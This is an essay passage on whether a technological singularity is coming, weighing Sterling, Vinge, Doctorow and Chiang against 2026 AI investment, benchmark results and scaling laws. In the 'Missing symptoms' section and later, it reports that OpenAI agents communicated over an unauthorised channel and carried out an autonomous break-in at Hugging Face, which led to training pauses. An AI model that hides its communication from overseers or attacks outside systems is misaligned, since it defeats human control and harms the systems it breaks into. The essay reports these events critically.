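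Drum and Dvorsky were right about the money. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft made $207 billion of AI-related capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks such spending, puts the quarter at over $210 billion, and his *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) gives the four companies' plans for the whole year as $720–740 billion. Much of this spending now exceeds the cash that the businesses bring in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, adds up the free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, which is the cash left after running costs and investment. Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

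| Figure | Amount | What kind of figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending of the four companies, third quarter | $207 billion | Analysts' total from unaudited quarterly results | Business Standard |
| The same, full year 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company guidance, partly unspent | Fitzgerald |
| Google Cloud revenue, third quarter | $30.7 billion, up 103% | Unaudited | Business Standard |
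| Amazon Web Services revenue, third quarter | $46 billion, up 39% | Unaudited | Business Standard |
| Free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, third quarter | −$45.2 billion (a year earlier, +$36.4 billion) | Unaudited | Finance.ua |
| Anthropic's share sale | $81.3 billion | Press report of money raised | UA.News |

The cloud figures are only indirect evidence of income from AI, since both businesses also rent out ordinary computing. The size of the investment is clearer than whether it will pay off. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value the day after they reported, as investors wondered how they would fund it all. Google's search engine now answers questions directly, as Dvorsky's researcher had in mind, but Google's managers admit that the answers don't yet earn as much from advertising as the old list of links. Growth in search revenue fell from 19 percent in the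 first quarter to 12 percent in the third. Still, the companies do have a business model, though it may be a bad one, and they can build a great deal of AI at a loss before they stop.

Another contributor to the same Edge collection argued that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in our lifetime would make it reasonable to spend 1 percent of GDP on studying the issue. A 2013 news item that took Sterling's side, *HEY, LET'S SPEND $400 BILLION RESEARCHING "THE SINGULARITY"*, mocked the idea. Four companies now plan to spend nearly twice that amount in a single year, though they will spend it on building the machines and not on deciding what to do about them.

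Sterling could reply that none of these companies wants a singularity, because they want customers and a runaway machine would be bad for customers. OpenAI's position partly supports this. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". The company would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of the future, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). But the same statement proposes building systems that surpass people while people stay in charge of them. Vinge's definition requires only superhuman intelligence, so at least one powerful group is openly trying to bring about the main ingredient. Nobody has to want the runaway itself for it to happen. Drum had already said that if the singularity came, it would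 grow naturally out of better and better AI, without anyone drawing up a business model for it.

### Missing symptoms and earlier shocks

In the Edge essay, Sterling argues that the symptoms of a singularity were absent. Computer hardware was not accelerating "beyond all hope of control", he writes, and machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. He adds that the phones and cloud services of 2013 had little in common with the artificial minds people had imagined in the 1990s. Nobody can test the claim about self-awareness. The claim about hardware has held up better than the 2026 spending might suggest, because the boom depends on investors every quarter and so is not beyond all hope of control.

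Other symptoms have since appeared. In his talk Sterling traced the idea back to von Neumann, who, in Brand's paraphrase, worried about change "beyond social control or even comprehension". The economist Noah Smith reports on his blog Noahpinion that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, and that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. There have been some lapses of control too. Exame, citing the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated over an unauthorised channel in July and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Sterling's list was a fair description of January 2013, but it couldn't justify his lack of worry about what would come later.

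In 2004 Sterling had also looked for earlier events that resembled a singularity, and named the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb arrived suddenly, changed the world and seemed to open a new era, but it "turned out to be not our friend" and became one more tool and problem among many. LSD feels world-changing to the person who takes it, but by 2004 it had almost disappeared. Computer viruses multiply exponentially across the internet. Sterling seems to have meant that people adapt even to a real shock, that feeling you have had a revelation is poor evidence that you have, and that exponential growth can produce a nuisance instead of a new kind of being.

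These are good warnings against excitement, but none of the three examples involves the mechanism that Good described. An atomic bomb doesn't design a better bomb, and an ordinary virus copies itself without becoming more intelligent. The bomb also offers little reassurance, because it blended in with other problems partly because governments spent decades restraining its use, and it could still destroy a civilisation within hours.

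### Life afterwards

After arguing that a singularity was unlikely, Sterling imagined what one would be like. In theory nobody can describe the world after a singularity, but he thought a few things were safe to say. People would still die, would find most of their lives banal, and wouldn't feel that they were "post" anything. It would all be messy, and there would be several singularities on different schedules, with more continuing to come.

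This part of the talk has aged best. Sterling pointed out in 2004 that computer networks had advanced quickly while water networks had not. Smith observes similar unevenness in 2026, when AI has reached mathematicians before truck drivers, and long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade earlier. Smith believes that machines smarter than people are already here, and writes, "And yet…the world remains much the same." He says most people use AI every day but still commute, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck. Overall employment hasn't changed much, and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence has arrived and most people didn't notice, because it "turned out to be kind of incremental".

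Smith's evidence is broad, and national averages can hide a lot of disruption in particular jobs. A technology can also seem dull to its users and still do damage elsewhere. Business Standard reports that people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link on only 8 percent of visits. This is a small convenience for the person searching, but it could be a disaster for a website that depends on visitors. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier in September because heavy use of GPT-6 Astra was straining its computers.

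Sterling's prediction that life after a singularity will feel banal creates a problem for the rest of his case, because it means that ordinary-feeling life is no evidence that a singularity hasn't happened. In 2004 he had cited his observation that the world was "still intelligible" as evidence against Vinge's forecast. A world can feel banal without being intelligible, since people can get used to things they don't understand, but the two are easy to confuse.

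Vinge had said that without superhuman minds the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Sterling quoted this phrase in both 2004 and 2013. He thought it described 2004 very well, and in 2013 he wrote that people were getting this glut in place of a singularity. If Smith is right, people in 2026 have both superhuman minds and an unabsorbed glut, so Vinge was wrong to treat them as alternatives.

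People disagree about why so little has changed. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames bottlenecks such as governance, which would mean the changes are only delayed. Smith takes seriously the possibility that human beings are already near the useful limit at some mental tasks, but he still expects large effects because machines have advantages that don't depend on being cleverer. They can be copied as fast as people can build data centres. They could also learn know-how that no single employee can write down, such as the many small tricks behind the mirrors that the German firm Zeiss makes for chip factories. Three or four years without much change are weak evidence against such effects, since companies would need time to build the equipment and record what their workers do.

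### Three ways to stop one

Sterling described one reaction to the singularity as a "resistance" around the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted people to give up selected technologies. Sterling sympathised. "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about," he said. Nine years later he told Edge's readers that a singularity deserved no more worry than a landing of Martians. His earlier worry doesn't depend on runaway machine intelligence, and data centres full of AI agents doing office work are a fair example of industrialised cognition.

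He then asked how a society could slow down a runaway technology, and gave three answers:

1. Scientists could honour restraint instead of dangerous discoveries, perhaps with a Nobel Prize for relinquishment, and so regulate themselves.
2. Commerce could destroy the prestige of science by turning researchers into mercenaries, though Sterling thought that this would still be dangerous.
3. After a singularity technology had levelled a few cities, a world government could impose surveillance and lock up the technologists. In a gentler version, benevolent non-governmental organisations would do the policing.

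The pauses of 2026 come closest to self-regulation. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused some of its most advanced training and was moving resources into safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, TIME, 2026). It did so because of the Hugging Face break-in, which ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described as an autonomous cyberattack. On 6 September Pachocki published an essay calling for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns until laboratories shared safety standards. Days later Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui noted that agreement would be hard to reach. Later that month the company temporarily stopped training and testing its most powerful models.

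By the end of November the proposals had gone further. Pachocki's ceiling would hold until developers could monitor their models better. Anthropic put off the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if safety work fell short. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safeguarding them. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time.

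Sterling was right that researchers might come to treat restraint as a virtue, but wrong about commerce, which he expected to weaken dangerous science by taking away the glory. Instead, commerce paid for the data centres and gave each company a reason not to stop alone. OpenAI acknowledged this in its November proposal for common thresholds, which are meant to keep cautious companies from losing business to reckless ones.

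No city has been levelled, and nobody has gone to prison for training a language model. But Amodei argued that voluntary measures were not enough, and proposed a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each training run and submit their models to government agencies or licensed auditors. A regulator could block the release of a model it judged too dangerous. Independent experts, somewhat like Sterling's benevolent organisations, would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Sterling's list did not include ordinary laws of this kind, passed before a catastrophe and enforced by inspectors.

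None of these measures had visibly slowed the building of data centres by the end of October. The four companies' spending plans for the year were slightly lower than in July, but only because Microsoft had cut $5 billion from its own. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries of computing capacity from other firms.

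## Whether the software for a mind would ever be found

Data centres supply computing power, but somebody still has to find software that turns it into intelligence. Vinge based his dates mainly on the growth of hardware, so the need for software was the weakest point in his forecast, as he recognised. In his 2007 talk, he called it plausible that the singularity would not arrive because people would never learn how to "do the software". Cory Doctorow and Ted Chiang later made a narrower version of this argument. They accept that language models are good at some things, but doubt that making them bigger and better leads to a mind.

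### Vinge's signs of failure

Vinge had already considered in 1993 what people would notice if the singularity were not coming. He named two well-known opponents of thinking machines, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see truths that no program could reach. Searle argues that a program that shuffles symbols by rule doesn't understand them. Only Penrose's argument limits what a machine can do. If Searle is right, a machine that understands nothing could still beat everyone at every intellectual activity, which is all that Good's definition requires.

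Vinge also considered the possibility that brains are much more powerful than generally believed. At a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, one group thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. A third group suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally think. If so, the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

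Even that gap would close fairly soon if hardware kept improving. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows a thousandfold in 15 years and ten-billionfold in 50, so even on the gloomiest estimate parity would arrive in about 2042 instead of about 2007. Hardware would have to stall for the singularity never to come. Vinge argued that this could happen because chips get harder to design as they improve, and if engineers can't automate the design work, they eventually can't keep up. In that case he expected performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably see the period as a golden age.

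Processor speeds leveled off around 2005, mostly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers kept increasing computing power by making many processors work in parallel, which turned out to suit neural networks very well.

In April 2005, at the USENIX computing conference, Vinge (2005) looked more closely at the programs. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Vinge's half-joking counterpoint was that the effectiveness of software, $S$, grows at best with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, $H$:

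$$S = k \log_2 H.$$

Each doubling of $H$ then adds the same amount, $k$, to $S$. After twenty years of Moore's law, the hardware is 1,024 times better, while $S$ has risen by $10k$. Vinge called this future "Legacy Software Forever". Its programmers spend their time searching through old code or reinventing it.

In his 2007 talk, Vinge developed the idea into a chain of causes. In his scenario, people go on writing software by hand, and the projects meant to exploit faster hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Fully automatic systems fail worst. Vinge noted that human air traffic controllers occasionally steer two aircraft into each other, but a bug could bring a dozen to the same point. Customers stop buying advanced chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though physics would allow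 further progress. Research on materials then stagnates, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers. Data storage is among the last things to stop improving, because its structure is simple. The world is left with superb entertainment and enormous databases, but no strong AI. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured nerds in old-folks homes in 2040 asking plaintively where the singularity was.

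Vinge argued that hardware progress depends on software, because people would stop paying for more computing power if nobody knew what to do with it. Computing power would therefore not keep growing for decades without a use.

He then sketched three futures for a world in which the software had failed:

- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction, and one "bad afternoon" of nuclear war finishes civilisation.
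- In "The Golden Age", population settles peacefully at around 3 billion, while education and the internet make ordinary people wiser than the old elites.
- In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation keeps falling and recovering, and its heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost techniques.

Vinge thought the last of these scenarios the most likely. Humanity has only one civilisation to learn from, so nobody knows how bad such a cycle could get. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements off the Earth, and launch costs at most a tenth of the $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram charged at the time. These scenarios describe what might happen if the software for a mind is never found, but they aren't evidence that it won't be.

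Vinge's chain starts with people continuing to write software by hand, but by 2026 AI developers had found another way. Vinge had anticipated this in the 2005 talk, where he listed programming as "training/teaching" as one possibility for software near a singularity and said hardware might now be powerful enough for neural networks to fulfill their promise. He expected such software to waste so much computing power that the programmers of 2005 would look frugal, and wondered about trusting it with people's lives. Demand for chips has risen, as the spending of Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft shows, whereas it falls in the Age of Failed Dreams.

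### Horses, locomotives and hammered pistons

A trained program may still lack whatever makes a mind. Doctorow (2020), a novelist and technology activist, made this argument in *Full Employment*, a July 2020 column for the magazine *Locus*, more than two years before ChatGPT. He wrote that he could no more see a path from better machine learning to general AI than from better horse-breeding to an internal combustion engine.

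In *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*, published in November 2020, Doctorow (2020) wrote that machine learning finds correlations in data but has no theory of what causes them. A doorbell camera that has learned which shapes go with faces may therefore mistake melting snow for a stranger and alert its owner. He argued that all the leading definitions of intelligence include comprehension, and that getting better at correlation doesn't produce comprehension, even if the results sometimes come close. He concluded that no amount of improvement in machine learning would add up to intelligence.

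The argument depends entirely on the claim that correlation can't grow into comprehension, and the analogy with horse breeding does little to support it. A breeder can only choose among the foals that horses produce, and none of them will be an engine. But the analogy assumes that predicting text is as different from reasoning as a horse is from an engine, which is the point in dispute.

Doctorow's second comparison is better. People understood pistons long before they had engines, and a very good blacksmith could have hammered one out if he threw away enough failures. The engine would have been "halting and unreliable", and the only way to make it reliable would have been to replace hammering with casting and machining. Here the early product does work a little, and Doctorow identifies precision as what it lacks. The comparison also yields a testable prediction that machine learning will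 improve for a while and then get stuck at a level of reliability that further refinement can't raise.

Cory Doctorow's 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, takes its title from automation theory, in which a centaur is a person assisted by a machine and a reverse centaur is a person who has to assist one. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) illustrates the first with a driver whose car warns him when he drifts out of his lane, and the second with Amazon's van drivers. The book replaces the engine in Doctorow's 2020 analogy with a locomotive. He writes that more chips and training data will not make a superintelligence, "and no horse is going to foal a locomotive".

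The Washington Monthly reviewer thought this settled the matter. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that quotes the passage, objects to the idea that language models will never get much beyond their present ability. Its author credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to draft the section containing this objection. Doctorow also moves from "a conscious being" in one sentence to superintelligence in the next, although a machine might have consciousness or superintelligence without the other.

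Most of Doctorow's book is about money and work. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, which summarizes the book's claims, Doctorow (2026) calls AI a normal technology inside an exceptionally dangerous investment bubble. He is much more worried about austerity after the bubble bursts than about a "word-guessing program" that learns enough words to wake up as a vengeful god. He could be right about the bubble even if he is wrong that improving chatbots won't produce a mind. But he also says that a chatbot can't do your job, and that claim depends on how much better chatbots get.

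### A blurry copy of the web

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) proposed a more specific way for a text predictor to fall short, starting with the example of a photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan showing three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, every room was labelled 14.13. To save space, the copier's software had stored only one of three similar-looking labels and printed it three times. Such compression is lossy, meaning that it permanently discards information. The copied labels were sharp, so the wrong ones looked correct.

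Chiang then asked readers to imagine squeezing all the text on the web into a hundredth of the space by storing only its statistical regularities. A program that answered questions from such a file could give the gist in new words, but it would have to invent whatever was missing. He thought ChatGPT was a lot like this. Its "hallucinations", or plausible falsehoods, were like the wrong room sizes, and its rewording made it look as if it understood, just as we trust a student who paraphrases a textbook more than one who recites it.

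Chiang also took up the best objection to this view, which is that compressing text as tightly as possible requires understanding it. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter believes this, and so offers a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia. If a file contains a million sums, for example, the shortest way to store them is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could also do sums that were never in the file. A language model that has compressed the web this well may have understood something. Chiang replied that GPT-3, the model behind ChatGPT, hadn't. It almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, but with five digits its accuracy fell to 10 percent. Its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1, although many web pages explain how to.

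A week later, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, replied that the model was doing a different kind of compression. The post treats everything people have written as a random sample of what they might have written. On this view, training removes the randomness, as water is removed from orange juice to make concentrate, and the model adds randomness back to produce some version of the original.

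Chiang's own example shows why the difference matters. A million additions of five-digit numbers take up a little under 20 megabytes as plain text. Each of the two numbers in a sum can have 90,000 values, so recording which sums the file contains takes

$$2\log_2 90{,}000 \approx 33 \text{ bits}$$

per sum, or about 4 megabytes in all. The rules of addition fit into a few hundred bytes. A model that kept the rules and forgot which sums were in the file would have thrown away nearly everything, and would be a hopeless copy, but it could add any two numbers. Losing information therefore isn't proof of failing to understand. What matters is which information the model lost.

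If Chiang is right, a model should do worse the less a question resembles anything on the web. On the frozen-concentrate view, it can answer a question nobody has asked before if training captured the rule behind the answer. GPT-3's performance on arithmetic fitted Chiang's view better.

Chiang also said that the comparison to a blurry copy would stop applying if a model's output became good enough to train the next model, because the output would then be as good as the input. He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. Reinforcement learning comes close to meeting his condition. The model learns from its own attempts at a task, but only because something outside it, such as a program that checks the results, separates good output from bad.

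### Ten thousand choices and twenty-four lessons

A year and a half later, Chiang (2024) made a different argument in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, that art results from a great many choices. By his estimate, a writer makes about ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, whereas someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. He allowed for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images to get twenty for an exhibition, and Chiang thought that someone with such fine control could deserve to be called an artist.

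This is a good argument about who deserves credit for a picture, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could outthink people. If a user makes a one-sentence request for a proof and gets back a thousand steps, the user chose almost none of them, but the proof is still either right or wrong. A program can also fill in missing choices without averaging or imitating, by trying several and keeping the one that works.

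In the same essay, Chiang borrowed a distinction from the computer scientist François Chollet, who defines skill as how well you perform a task and intelligence as how efficiently you learn new skills. In a 2019 experiment, researchers taught rats to drive small plastic vehicles toward food in twenty-four five-minute trials. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays chess better than any person, played forty-four million games in training. Chiang concluded that AlphaZero is highly skilled but not very intelligent. He added that nobody could then write a program that learned even a simple task in twenty-four trials without advance information about the task.

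He was a little generous to the rats, because a five-minute session leaves time for many attempts at steering. But his standard is good because it requires a machine to cope with something new, as people do when they first see an overturned lorry on the road, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of art or consciousness.

### What the tests found

A fair test of the blurry copy argument needs problems whose answers the model hasn't seen. Many popular tests don't meet this requirement. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, partly because its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

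FrontierMath Tier 4 is better suited to the purpose. It consists of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which doesn't publish most of them. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, or 42 problems out of 43, and later solved the last one, which no AI had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

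The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first version had 50 problems, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. But those errors can't explain much of the rise. If errors were about as common in Tier 4 as in the rest of FrontierMath, and nobody could have got credit on a flawed problem, a perfect solver would still have scored nearly 60 percent in 2025.

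This is very hard to explain if the model is a blurry copy of the web. If it found the solutions by interpolating between proofs already online, as Chiang thought ChatGPT did when it described losing a sock in the style of the Declaration of Independence, then interpolation can solve research problems and is no longer much of a limitation. Chiang's description of GPT-3 may have been fair in 2023, but it doesn't fit the models of 2026, at least in mathematics.

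ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the rat example. Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how well a system learns something new, and this one puts the player into small games without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. These scores are roughly comparable because the foundation treats its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, as the fair basis for comparison. Astra scored 99.9 percent the same day with a second harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing which information stays available to the model.

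Chiang wrote in August 2024 that the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations was "still a long way off". Two years later, a model called Astra had much of this ability, at least in small puzzle games. Developers had six months to prepare for this type of game, so some of the gain may come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

METR's time horizons are the best check on Doctorow's hammered-piston analogy, because they measure how long a task can get before a model becomes unreliable. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). By February 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR then measured at least 16 hours for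 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a little over eight doublings in three years.

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Even so, if machine learning has a limit of the kind Doctorow described, models had not reached it by early 2026. He might reply that reinforcement learning is the new process and that text prediction corresponds to the hammering. That would preserve his comparison, but in 2020 he applied it to machine learning as a whole, which includes reinforcement learning.

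### Where the skeptics still have a case

A machine that succeeds half the time is not one to leave alone with anything important. Suppose an agent is equally likely to ruin its task in any hour. With a 50 percent horizon of $h$ hours, its chance of finishing a task of $t$ hours is

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

For $h = 16$, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real agents don't fail at such an even rate, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that an agent that succeeds half the time on long tasks is dependable only on much shorter ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful 4- to 8-hour agent tasks at OpenAI still needed human intervention. Under the formula, the length of the tasks an agent can do dependably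 grows in proportion to its horizon, $h$.

Models also still make mistakes that a person with comparable abilities would not. Astra solved 42 out of 43 research problems, but on the standard harness it struggled with games that ordinary people finish. Such errors are harder to guard against than human ones because people don't know where to look for them. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow similarly warned about letting a system with unavoidable errors make decisions to kill too fast for anyone to review, though he thought the most dangerous use of AI in war so far had been to help people avoid responsibility.

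The skeptics' strongest remaining argument is that all these successes involve problems with checkable answers. A mathematics problem has a solution, a game has a winning state, and METR can score its tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems. In 2005 Vinge described a class of "Mongo Projects", very large things that people badly want but can't specify, though they are sure they will recognise success. A good novel and a good research programme are both like this.

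*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested something similar by giving AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases and came out before GPT-6 Astra. Still, the outcome is what one would expect if models had become excellent at reaching a defined goal but remained mediocre at deciding what was worth finding out.

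Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030, which is about four years away. In 2007 he defined it as surpassing people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no model has met that standard. If METR's horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to more than a century of full-time work by the end of 2030. Vinge advised his USENIX audience never to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and METR would need much longer tasks to test whether this trend is holding.

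## Chiang's argument: intelligence cannot simply raise itself

In his March 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Ted Chiang argues that even if somebody finds the software for a mind, that mind may not be able to improve itself (Chiang, 2021). He grants, for the sake of argument, a machine as capable as a person, and asks why it should lead to anything more capable. His later essays on ChatGPT deal instead with what language models can do.

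Chiang opens with St Anselm of Canterbury, who in the eleventh century argued roughly that God is the greatest being anyone can imagine, and that a God who exists is greater than one who doesn't, so God exists. Critics reply that you can't define something into existence. Chiang thinks I. J. Good made a similar mistake by including the ability to design better machines in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

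The comparison is about half right, since a lot does follow from Good's definition. But Anselm concluded that God exists, whereas Good concluded only that if people build such a machine, it can build a better one. If machine A is the best that people can design, and A designs better than people do, then A ought to be able to design something better than itself. The same reasoning gives a third machine and a fourth, but it shows only that each is better than the last, and the differences could be very small.

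Chiang says he hasn't proved an intelligence explosion impossible, and he doubts that anyone could. He asks for better reasons to believe in one.

### A ladder of clever people

Chiang imagines recursive self-improvement happening to people. He uses IQ, without endorsing it, because he thinks believers in an intelligence explosion assume that a single number can capture intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 300 would have to know how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350. The person with 350 would know how to get someone to 400, and so on.

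If intelligence worked like this, he argues, the lowest steps should be the easiest, and we should see people taking them. Many people have IQs of 130 and a few have 160, but none of them has found a way to raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100, or to make an animal smarter. Perhaps it takes an IQ of 300 to raise anyone else's, and even then that person might only be able to raise others to 200. If $f(x)$ is the highest IQ that a person with IQ $x$ can give to someone else, an explosion needs $f(x) > x$ at every step, but in this example $f(300) = 200$. The world would gain many very smart people, but intelligence would then stop rising.

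A blog post in reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, denies that AI researchers think a single number captures intelligence. It also objects that the steps in Chiang's argument are too large. A teacher with an IQ of 300 may be unable to produce a student with an IQ of 350, but a student with 301 is easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would also reach 350.

They cover it only if the steps stay the same size. The computer scientist Toby Walsh had explained the difficulty five years earlier. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, described a system in which each improvement is half as large as the one before. Such a system can improve an infinite number of times without ever getting past double its original intelligence. If the blogger's first step is from 300 to 301 and the later ones shrink in this way, the whole infinite series comes to

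$$300 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 302.$$

Walsh thought that most AI systems up to 2016 had behaved somewhat like this, improving quickly at first and then with great difficulty. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but not runaway growth in its intelligence.

I think the main weakness of the ladder is that its examples are all people. Engineers can add neurons to a neural network at will, or try ten thousand small changes to it and keep whichever scores best, but nobody can do either to a living brain. We may have failed to raise anyone's IQ from 70 to 100 more because brains are hard to alter than because we aren't clever enough.

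Whole populations have made gains of about that size. Raw scores on IQ tests rose during the twentieth century, usually estimated at around three points a decade, so an average person of 1920 would score roughly 70 by the standards of a century later. Walsh mentions this rise, the Flynn effect, as an example of how slow such improvement is. Researchers disagree about how much of it is intelligence and how much is familiarity with abstract puzzles. No genius caused the rise, and the usual explanations include schooling and better nutrition.

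### Knobs

Chiang doubts that anyone could raise a system's intelligence without understanding how the system works. He quotes a remark credited to the IBM engineer Emerson Pugh, that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. His example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know the origin of every one of its 959 body cells and have mapped every connection between its 302 neurons (a human brain has about 86 billion), but they still can't fully explain its behaviour.

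Believers in an intelligence explosion answer that there may be "intelligence knobs", which a designer could turn up without understanding the rest. Chiang wasn't sure there were many good candidates, so he examined the most popular one, faster hardware. Suppose a program as capable as an average human programmer runs for a year on a computer a hundred times faster. That is like locking the programmer in a room for a century. At a thousand lines of code a day, the programmer would almost have time to write Windows XP, which reportedly had 45 million lines. But building a more intelligent AI would take a research breakthrough, which an average programmer might never make, no matter how much time they had.

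This is a good argument against speed. But a better candidate had been in print for more than a year. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws for language models. They trained many networks of different sizes, on different amounts of text, and measured how badly each predicted text it hadn't seen. The error fell along a smooth curve as the networks, the data and the computation grew. For computation $C$, used efficiently, the error $L$ followed

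$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times as much computation thus multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. Details such as the number of layers in the network made little difference over a wide range. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, which was much the same kind of network as GPT-2 but had over a hundred times as many adjustable numbers, and it could do many things that GPT-2 couldn't.

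Choosing a network's size and the amount of training data is very close to turning a knob. Engineers set both and run the training, and they don't need to know what the finished network is doing inside. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* makes this its main objection to Chiang, calling computation "the primary 'intelligence knob' we possess" and pointing out that a person can't attach a second brain to the first.

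Evolution is an older example. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen lists the number of neurons in various animals: about 16 million in a frog, 71 million in a house mouse, 760 million in a cat, and 86 billion in a person. He accepts that each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, since a cat has eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but is not as good at catching mice as one might expect. Despite these diminishing returns, evolution went from worms to people without anyone understanding how brains work.

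Speed has also turned out to be more useful than Chiang allowed. Since 2024 developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models tend to get more problems right when they have more time. The programmer in the locked room benefits from the extra years if the work can be checked.

The scaling laws weaken Chiang's doubts about knobs more than they support the intelligence explosion. Under the formula above, halving the error takes $2^{20}$ times as much computation, or about a million times. Lower error at predicting text is also not the same as more intelligence, and people have to test each new model to find out what it can do. Most importantly, people turned this knob and paid for each turn. Walsh noted in 2016 that recent progress came largely from bigger data sets and networks. He took this as evidence against a singularity, because the networks had grown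 without improving the methods that trained them.

A machine could turn the knob on itself by making the same chips do more. Chiang's next example bears on this.

### A compiler that improves itself once

A computer's processor can carry out only very simple instructions, in the form of numbers. Programmers almost always write in a more readable language, such as C, and a program called a compiler translates their text (the source code) into these instructions. There are usually many correct translations, and some run much faster than others.

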